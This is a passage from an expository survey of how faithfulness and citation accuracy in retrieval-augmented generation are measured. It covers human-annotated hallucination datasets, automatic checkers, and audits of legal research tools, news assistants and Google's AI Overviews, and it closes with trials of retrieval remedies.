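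More recent open models did not necessarily do better. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% on ALCE for Llama 3.1 70B. The scoring rules can matter as much as the model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's citation precision in one setup was 39.5% under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under a revised version of them.

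### What human annotators found

Validating an automatic score requires answers that people have checked. The main collection for RAG is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 tasks. The models had to answer everyday questions using three retrieved passages each, describe restaurants and bars using business records and customer reviews, or summarize news articles.

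Two annotators, each with a degree in English, communications or a related field, independently marked the exact words that the source didn't support. A third review followed when their results differed considerably. They sorted the marked text into four types:

- Evident conflict directly contradicts the source. One passage gave weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as best for 3D ultrasound pictures, and a model gave weeks 20 to 32.
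- Subtle conflict shifts the meaning, for example by replacing a term with a stronger or weaker one.
- Evident baseless information adds details for which the source has no evidence.
- Subtle baseless information adds inferences, opinions or common assumptions.

Baseless information was far more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. Overall, 43.1% of responses contained at least one marked passage, but the rate depended heavily on the model and the task. These percentages follow from the published counts:

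| Responses with unsupported content (%) | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 | 84 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 93 | 65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 95 | 31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52 | 86 | 46 |

All six models date from 2023, so the rates don't describe current systems. Some of the errors were also rather technical. If a business record had an empty field for WiFi and the model wrote that there was no WiFi, the claim counted as baseless. So did details that may well be true but weren't in the source, such as a local official's name. Niu and colleagues labeled such cases separately so that other researchers can exclude them.

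The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses about whether there was any unsupported content, but on only 78.8% about exactly which words were unsupported. If trained people disagree this often about where an error is, we can't expect an automatic check to match any one of them perfectly.

### How well automatic scores match people

Published agreement rates vary widely, mostly because some tests are much easier than others. RAGAS agreed with human annotators in 95% of comparisons, but there were only 50. Each paired an answer ChatGPT wrote from a Wikipedia page with one it wrote without the page. The pages covered events after the model's training data ended, so the ungrounded answer was usually easy to spot. The result doesn't show that RAGAS can find one unsupported claim among ten. The same study suggests that splitting the answer into claims, as RAGAS does, helps. When Es and colleagues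 instead asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, agreement fell to 72%.

To test RAGChecker, Ru and colleagues had two people compare 280 pairs of answers. RAGChecker's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the evaluators' overall preferences, compared with 0.70 between the two evaluators. The evaluators judged correctness and completeness, so this result validates RAGChecker's comparison with the reference answer but not its faithfulness score. ALCE's automatic verdicts agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision.

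Accuracy also varies with the kind of text. *MiniCheck* compares 18 checkers on ten sets of human-labeled claims. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, but ranged from 87.8% on one set to 59.2% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. No checker scored above 60.0% on ExpertQA. When such different methods all score this low, the labels may be part of the problem. Even so, a published average may not apply to a firm's specialized documents.

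Judges can also be biased toward one verdict. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations in RAGTruth, it flagged 97.9% of the responses that contained them, but only 46.9% of its flags were right. For the business descriptions, it flagged every response that contained a hallucination, and 64.3% of its flags were right, roughly the same result as flagging everything. Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model trained on part of the collection, caught 80.7% of the responses with hallucinations overall, and 76.9% of its flags were right. It had the advantage of learning from the same annotators whose labels it had to predict.

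In a small test by Zhang and colleagues, HHEM caught 67.2% of hallucinated answers to questions but only 32.2% of hallucinated summaries. The researchers explain that most sentences in a hallucinated summary are accurate, which keeps the score for the whole text high. HHEM also wrongly flagged 13.4% of the good answers and 20.6% of the good summaries.

Such error rates matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers contain unsupported content, as with GPT-4's answers to questions in RAGTruth, and that HHEM's error rates for questions apply. Of 1,000 answers, HHEM flags 34 of the 50 bad ones and 127 of the 950 good ones. The measured hallucination rate is then about 16%, and four out of five flags are false alarms. If twice as many answers were bad, the measured rate would rise only to about 19%. A small difference between two good models on a leaderboard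 may therefore come from the detector rather than the models.

### Context sensitivity

Two studies from 2026 test cheaper signals. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) tests whether a sentence becomes more probable when the passages are in the prompt. A language model reads a finished answer twice, with and without the passages, and the detector computes for each sentence:

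gap = average over tokens of [log p(token | passages) − log p(token | no passages)]

Suppose the model gives "16" a probability of 0.8 with the 2026 policy and 0.05 without it. The gap for this token is ln(0.8/0.05), or about 2.8. If "full" in "full pay" has a probability of 0.30 with the policy and 0.25 without it, the gap is only about 0.2. A small gap is suspicious because the passages barely made the words more likely.

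Bouke compared this signal with other methods on the same sentences from three benchmarks. The table shows the probability that a method ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, where 0.5 is chance. AlignScore is another trained fact-checker, and the judge is an open model with 14 billion parameters.

| | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
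|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| *MiniCheck* | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Gap with and without passages | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

Every method did worst on RAGBench. Bouke's explanation is that a model can often produce a short factual answer from memory, so even a supported answer barely depends on the passages. The documents in RAGBench are also longer, and the experiment truncated about a quarter of them.

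With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap scored 0.717 on RAGTruth and needed about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing power. But the trained checker from *MiniCheck* scored 0.831 with only about 1.7 times as much computing power as this version of the gap. The gap is therefore mainly useful when no suitable trained checker is available.

Scoring sentences individually is worth the extra work. On RAGTruth, using each sentence's own gap scored 0.745, while using the whole answer's gap for every sentence scored 0.690. This is consistent with HHEM's difficulty with long summaries.

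As Bouke acknowledges, the gap doesn't flag a sentence that is faithful to a wrong passage either.

### Evidence graphs

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tests whether embedding similarity, which many retrievers rely on, can also reveal unsupported answers. The method builds a graph whose nodes are the question, the retrieved passages and the sentences of the answer. It links a passage to the question, to an answer sentence or to another passage if their embeddings are similar enough. An answer scores high if its sentences have many links to passages, and low if they have none.

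On 875 test answers to questions from RAGTruth, the full method scored 0.556 on the same scale as in the table above, barely better than chance. Its simplest part, the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage, scored slightly higher, at 0.589.

Grounded answers had slightly higher average scores than hallucinated ones for the three Llama 2 models, but lower average scores for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Shen suggests that the Llama models drift away from the wording of the passages when they hallucinate, while GPT models stay close to it. For example, when asked how to clean under a laptop's keys without removing them, GPT-4 added an unsupported step in words so close to the passages that its answer got the highest possible score.

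That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is limited. At the rates Shen reports, the test set contains only about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and eleven from GPT-3.5. The reversal also depends on how similar two texts must be to be linked. Shen uses a threshold of 0.4 and considers it best because the split between the models is clearest there, but at 0.6 and above the difference is in the expected direction for all six models. A safer conclusion is that similar wording is weak evidence of support.

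### Supporting a claim and being its source

None of the measures based on support can show where the model got its answer. If a model names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a document that says so, it may have taken the answer from that document. It may also have answered from memory and then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues suspect happens often. The answer and citation are identical in both cases, so checking one against the other can't show which occurred.

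This is why their definition of a faithful citation requires the model to have used the cited text, as well as the text supporting the claim. Anyone can check support by reading the claim and the cited text, but checking use requires changing something and observing the result, because use depends on how the model produced the claim.

One test is to change the relevant fact in the document. If someone edits the policy in the prompt to read 18 weeks and the answer changes to 18, the document determined the answer, but if the answer stays at 16, something else did. The ClashEval experiment with altered drug doses and dates was in effect such a test, applied to answers instead of citations.

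Wallat and colleagues instead added text that shouldn't matter to other documents, typically a phrase of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin". Such a phrase contains no claim about penguins, so a model that cites the altered document for a statement about them has probably just matched the words. They counted only the reruns in which Command R+ repeated its original statement, which were 63–70% of the total.

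When the model had originally cited a document for something else, it cited the altered version in 55% of cases, about as often as it cited altered documents that were relevant but originally uncited. For random documents the rate was 12%, which suggests that matching words are seldom enough to get a document cited unless its subject is also related.

Some of the citations in this test may be less arbitrary than they look, because a page about penguins may be a reasonable source for a statement about emperor penguins once it contains the name. Rerunning the questions without the planted phrases would show how many citations change by chance. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added text doesn't alter how the model finds its answer, which they could verify only by examining the model's internal states.

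Some systems are designed to add citations only after writing an answer, which is stronger evidence that a passage can support an answer without the model having used it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. By their measure, these answers were almost as correct as those written with passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%). Citation scores distinguished the two methods in this case because the attached passages often failed to support the text.

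Citations can match an answer well without showing which passages the model used to write it. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a separate 8-billion-parameter model added citations to answers by Llama 3.1 70B without seeing Llama's own. Its citations scored 59.8% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 59.7% for Llama's. The smaller model had no part in writing the answers, so its citations can't record which passages Llama used.

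For a reader who only wants to verify a statement, it may not matter whether the model got it from the supporting document or from memory, since the document is useful either way. It matters more to a firm that maintains the documents. If the answer came from memory, the assistant may repeat it after the firm has corrected the document, even though the document no longer supports it.

Measuring directly whether a model used the retrieved passages is harder. Bouke's gap shows how much a sentence depends on the passages, but only for the model that computes the probabilities, and none of the models in that study had written the answers. Hu and colleagues trace how earlier text contributed to each part of an answer inside the generator, which is closer to a direct measure but requires access to the generator's weights. A firm that uses a commercial model over the internet usually lacks this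 access, but it can still edit a passage and ask the question again to see whether the answer changes.

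## Audits of systems in use

Outside auditors of a commercial product can only ask it questions, then compare the answers and citations with the facts and the cited pages. Because they can't edit the documents it searches, the cause of an error is harder to find than in a controlled experiment. But an audit tests the whole product as users receive it, including the document collection and the search.

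### Legal research tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues manually entered 202 legal questions into three commercial products. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles about legal practice written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval. They registered the questions before the test so that nobody could suspect them of choosing ones that made the tools fail.

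General legal research accounted for 80 of the questions, some of which came from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the date or the jurisdiction, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers graded an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited valid legal authority for its main points. They graded refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. They defined a hallucination as any false statement or unsupported citation, which includes citing a case that a higher court has since overruled, even if the answer follows from that case.

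The table shows percentages of all questions. The last column, which follows from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | about 45 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), published on LLRX, a site for legal researchers. All three products did better, but Ask Practical Law AI did so mostly by not giving complete answers. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it abstain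 less often. The benefit of retrieval may therefore be smaller than the difference between 43% and 17% suggests.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A single false statement was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

Grading legal answers requires judgment. A second person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. That is good agreement for this task, and the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large for grading differences to explain easily.

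### Causes of the legal errors

The products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers. They couldn't see which parts of a document the model had received, so the causes they give for the hallucinations are likely explanations. The percentages are shares of each product's hallucinated answers, and one answer can have several causes.

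| Contributing cause | Example | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Inapplicable authority | Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court. | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoning error | Westlaw wrote that a court had recognized players' rights to content in the game *Second Life*. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. | 28 | 61 | 49 |
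| Agreeing with a false premise | Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user who didn't know that Justice Ginsburg had joined the decision legalizing same-sex marriage. | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The Ginsburg example comes from a trial run before the main test. Agreement with false premises was rare in the test itself, accounting for 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, or about two answers.

The two products that search case law failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI's errors often began with retrieving the wrong document, so better search could prevent many of them. Westlaw's errors more often came from misstating documents that seemed relevant, so better search would do less to prevent them. Several of Westlaw's answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided, and others presented one side's argument as the court's ruling.

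### Which product to test

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to AI-Assisted Research, and granted it after they released their first results. The two products are also easy to confuse, because both run on the Westlaw platform and some law schools describe both as Westlaw products.

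The choice mattered because a tool that searches only practice articles lacks the documents to answer many questions about case law. Adding AI-Assisted Research to the test gave a better picture of what Thomson Reuters could offer. This product had twice the share of accurate answers, but also nearly twice the share of hallucinated ones. A Thomson Reuters executive had said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in it "to nearly zero".

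LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test, so Magesh and colleagues' results don't cover it. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution for similar reasons. LexisNexis also qualified its earlier advertising, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

### Tracing wrong answers to their passages

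A few of the legal errors can be traced to a particular document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case from 2010. The plaintiff was William Luther, and the document used the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words. The researchers think these overlaps made the document's embedding similar to the question's.

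The generator then attributed the opinion to Wilgarten, although its next sentence described an appeal against a decision by a Judge Ellis. A third judge, Brinkema, had written the opinion. The search had returned a distractor, and the generator used it to answer instead of abstaining. The link still led to a real case, so the response would satisfy a promise that covers only linked citations.

In another wrong answer, Lexis+ AI responded to a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* but which no court has overturned, so checking whether the cited case was still good law would not have revealed the error. This is a harder problem than the outdated leave policy because the outdated rule is in a document that is still valid.

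Westlaw's tool generated a statement that a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot extend them. The rules contain no such paragraph. The statement seems to come from one of the retrieved documents, a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that is probably no longer valid. The model apparently attributed the decision's claim to the rules, a more authoritative source.

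Westlaw also repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes the answer first, adds citations later and leaves out any case marked as bad law. If so, filtering out these citations leaves the overruled rule in the answer and removes the reader's easiest way to discover the problem.

### News: wrong sources and wrong facts

Audits of news answers show why wrong sources and wrong facts should be counted separately. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism of eight AI search tools: ChatGPT search, Perplexity and its paid version, DeepSeek search, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, and search with Grok 2 and Grok 3. Each tool received excerpts from news articles and had to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. Search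 Engine Land reports a total of 1,600 queries, which corresponds to ten articles from each of 20 publishers for every tool.

Nolan (2025) reports in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that AI search engines were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty. beSpacific quotes the researchers' findings that the search engines invented links and cited copied versions of articles. Paid chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee that the company's chatbot would cite the publisher's articles correctly.

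All of these errors are about sources. A tool that can't find the article an excerpt came from may still answer a question about the event correctly, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often the tools get the news wrong.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, examined both kinds of error. In 14 languages, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

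AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. So 25% of all answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem.

The distinction between poor sourcing and false answers matters most for Gemini. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing. The 76% therefore does not mean that three in four of its answers were false.

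In February 2025, the BBC had run a smaller study with the same method, and more than half of the answers had significant issues. DW describes the change since then as a minor improvement. The two headline figures aren't directly comparable, because the later study covered many more publishers and languages.

### News questions in 2026

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a more recent test by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reporting in six regional services and put them to six chatbots. The questions asked for details such as figures, places and named sources. They counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the BBC article.

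Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The six chatbots, which also included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o-mini, gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600, or about 12%. These questions were multiple-choice, and accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

Three language models sorted the errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find sufficiently relevant text. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a source on the same topic with different facts. When a chatbot retrieved a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer.

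This differs from the legal audit, where misreading was a leading cause of error. The chatbots in the news test were newer, but their task was also easier, because copying a figure from a news article takes less interpretation than working out what a court decided.

The questions in Hindi show how a substitute source leads to an error. One asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. This answer was faithful to the retrieved passage and may be defensible, since the test established only what the BBC had reported. But the user had no clear sign that the chatbot had used a different source.

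Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source for the Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made English sources more likely.

Access to the BBC's pages also affected the results. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC tells AI companies not to collect its pages and has threatened legal action. A company that complies is at a disadvantage in a test based on BBC articles, so some of what looks like poor retrieval may be a result of compliance.

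The researchers then changed one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions to create a false premise. Four leading chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions, but on the altered ones GPT-5 scored 19% and Grok 4 scored 70%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out only 59% but scored higher because its search often found the right facts anyway.

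Even an answer with correct facts and sources can mislead. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots sometimes get the facts right but fail on context and judgment in ways that lend support to conspiracy theories. The accuracy figures above do not measure such failures.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, reach more than two billion people, many of whom never chose to use a chatbot. Google has written that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Three groups of researchers have tested whether the cited pages support the summaries.

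Oumi, a company that builds models for checking claims, ran the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA through Google Search for The New York Times. It ran them first in October 2025, when a Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used 55,393 searches that were popular in the United States, of which 7,583 produced an overview. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and almost all of them produced an overview.

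| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest test | February 2026 | March 13 – April 21, 2026 | September 16–18, 2026 |
| Questions | Short factual questions | Popular searches | Health questions |
| Text used for the check | The cited extracts from each page | The full text of all pages the overview cites | The pages cited for each statement |
| Claims or statements with support | 67% | 89% | 57% (estimate) |

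The three rates differ mostly because the audits used different methods. Oumi checked claims only against the extracts that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page didn't count. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any page that the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues matched each statement to its own citations, so a true statement with the wrong link could fail their test but pass Xu and colleagues' test.

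The audits also used different automatic checkers. Xu and colleagues used a language model whose labels matched human judgments in 98 of 100 cases. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a classifier from Oumi, which classified only 47% of the statements as supported. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67% to be supported, compared with HallOumi's 54%, so the researchers corrected the overall figure to 57%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. This figure excludes statements without a citation, although 21% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims that cited nothing.

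Some of the difference is probably real. In Xu and colleagues' data, 95% of claims about health had support, but these came from only 74 overviews for popular searches. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a person's situation in detail. The pages Google finds for such a question are less likely to contain a direct answer, which leaves more for the model to add. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

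Xu and colleagues also separated missing support from contradiction. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that it would loop around without entering orbit.

The 11% total may be too high, because Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media posts and videos that the overviews cited. If those sources supported all the affected claims, the rate would fall to about 5%. The unsupported claims were also unevenly spread, with every claim supported in 42% of the overviews and fewer than half supported in 2.7%.

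### Correct answers without support

Oumi checked whether the overviews were correct as well as supported. In February 2026, about 91% of those it could assess answered the question correctly. An overview counted as supported only if every claim in it had support, including any extra details, and only 39% were both correct and supported.

Accuracy improved between the two rounds, but The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. A newer generator can evidently answer more questions correctly while making its answers harder to verify.

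Google replied that the study had "serious holes", and objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers a smaller version of SimpleQA that its own researchers have checked. Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three points. This answers the complaint about wrong reference answers fairly well, but not the one about typical searches.

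In the Nature experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the same SimpleQA questions correctly and 28% wrongly without retrieved passages. With overviews written by a Gemini 3 model, at most about 9% of the answers were wrong. Search therefore seems to remove around two-thirds of the errors on such questions, though the comparison is rough because Google uses a custom model for the overviews and Oumi left out questions whose cited extracts it couldn't recover.

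### Medical accuracy

Physicians wrote grading criteria for each HealthBench question, such as whether the answer states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply these criteria to the overviews. On earlier physician-graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another.

The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points came from missing content rather than false statements. Some of this is due to length, because the criteria were written for somewhat longer answers. On questions that called for an emergency referral, 95% of the overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency.

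The results on false statements depend on how specific the criterion is. When the criterion was simply that an overview contain no incorrect information, 93% passed. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made at least one such claim. One example was advice to check the blood level of a drug every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. A grader that isn't told what to look for will probably miss many such errors.

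How well the cited sources supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy. Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on the physicians' criteria, and the roughly 320 overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mainly from parametric memory, or write the answer first and then look for matching sources, as Wallat and colleagues suspected Command R+ of doing. The cited pages may also be incomplete or out of date.

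Measurement error could hide a weak relationship between citation support and medical accuracy. The support score for a single overview is imprecise because an average overview had only three or four statements that HallOumi could check, and the classifier disagreed with people on 19% of statements. Still, the result gives reason not to treat citations as a sign of medical accuracy. Citations were also missing from 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

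### Comparing audits

Suppose an assistant correctly answers "16 weeks" but cites the blog post, which doesn't give the firm's policy. Suzgun and Zou would count the answer as correct. The journalists in the EBU study would probably record a sourcing problem but no accuracy problem. Magesh and colleagues would count a hallucination. Xu and colleagues would accept the claim if the answer also cited the 2026 policy elsewhere. The same response can therefore raise the error rate in one audit and lower it in another.

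Error rates depend just as much on the choice of questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult legal questions, and they state that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. About half of the searches by Xu and colleagues were about sports. The tools the Tow Center tested had to identify an article, and they were wrong more than 60% of the time. The chatbots Suzgun and Zou tested had to choose among given answers, and they were wrong about 12% of the time. Because the tasks differed, these two figures can't show how much AI search improved between 2025 and 2026.

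Products also change faster than the published figures about them. Lexis+ AI's responses changed during the weeks of the legal test. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure from October 2025. Suzgun and Zou tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3, whose developers have since released the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The newer models may well make fewer mistakes when reading a page, but they would need better search or wider access to avoid errors caused by never finding the right article.

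Auditors can see what a product cites but not everything its model received. Oumi had to assume that the model read the cited extracts, and acknowledges that the model may have used other text on those pages or sources that Google doesn't show. A claim that the citations don't support can therefore still be faithful to the retrieved text.

Only 48% of the claims in Xu and colleagues' climate category had support, by far the lowest share of any topic. Many of these overviews answered weather searches with temperatures and chances of rain from Google's own weather data. The cited weather pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them, so correct forecasts counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers structured access to their data. For weather searches, a record of the data the model received would show whether its figures came from that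 data.

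## Trials of remedies

The audits traced some wrong answers to the search and others to the generator, and fixing one does little for the other. Researchers have tried improving the search, filtering its results, letting models search again, making models abstain more readily, and correcting answers afterwards.

### Better retrieval

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) proposes a remedy for passages that lose their context when a system splits documents. One of its examples is "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which names neither the company nor the quarter. A language model reads the whole document and one passage from it, then writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens explaining, for example, that the passage comes from ACME Corp's filing for the second quarter of 2023. The system adds this note to the start of the passage before it computes the embedding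 and builds the keyword index. It merges the results of the embedding and keyword searches, and a reranker can then select the best 20 passages from the top 150.

Anthropic measured the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 passages, averaged over collections that included code, fiction and scientific papers.

| Method | Relevant documents missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 5.7 |
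| Embeddings of passages with notes | 3.7 |
| The same, plus keyword search with notes | 2.9 |
| The same, plus reranking | 1.9 |

The full method cuts failed retrievals by 67%, so it finds about four more of every 100 relevant documents. Writing the notes had a one-time cost of about $1.02 per million tokens of documents, while the reranker adds a delay to every question. For collections under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, Anthropic suggests skipping retrieval and putting everything in the prompt.

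For the firm, a note such as "from the 2023 leave policy" would restore the date that the passage lost. The generator could use the note too, if the firm passes it to the generator. But the model that writes the notes processes one document at a time, so its notes can't show that a 2026 policy has replaced the 2023 one.

Anthropic's figures also measure only retrieval. Anthropic asserts in the post that fewer failed retrievals directly improve results on later tasks, but in *DeclineCraft*, query rewriting and reranking barely raised accuracy and made models worse at abstaining.

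### Checking passages before answering

Corrective RAG, which Shi-Qi Yan and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a check between the search and the answer. A small model, the evaluator, reads the question with one passage at a time and scores the passage's relevance from −1 to 1. These scores determine the next step. The thresholds below are for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

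- If at least one passage scores above 0.59, the system keeps the search results. It cuts them into strips of three sentences, scores each strip and gives the best five to the generator.
- If every passage scores below −0.99, the system discards them all and searches the web.
- In all other cases, the system combines the best strips with web results.

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system with the original evaluator, a different generator and Wikipedia in place of Google. On 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, ordinary RAG answered 51.4% correctly and the corrective version 54.4%, compared with 54.9% for the original system. Ordinary RAG used only the top passage in this comparison, so part of the corrective version's three-point gain may come from having more text.

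The 54.4% result also involved no web search. When the evaluator rejected every passage, the rebuilt system answered from parametric memory and was right 36.1% of the time. Those answers can't be grounded, because the system had discarded the passages.

Yalavarthi calls web search essential for the middle category, but the results don't clearly support this. Adding Wikipedia raised accuracy in that category from 19.3% to 23.0%, but reported accuracy on all questions fell to 53.2%. The paper doesn't explain how both can be true.

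Yalavarthi estimated how much each word contributed to the evaluator's score. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score most when the passage was about Feilden, but lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria. A correct passage for "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly matches names and relies less on meaning.

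That conclusion rests on nine examples, but other results fit it. On science questions, which seldom name anyone, the evaluator put 88.3% in the middle category. On questions about a person's religion, it usually accepted the passages, but only 5.0% of the answers were right. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer.

Such an evaluator would be little help with the leave policies. It would probably accept both, since they name the same firm and the same benefit.

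*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) combines passage checks with several other safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B first answers without retrieval, and the system keeps this answer if its claims get a high enough confidence score. Otherwise the system searches trusted sites on the subject and, if necessary, the open web. It drops irrelevant passages, writes a new answer and checks each claim against the remaining text. If neither search produces an answer that passes, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

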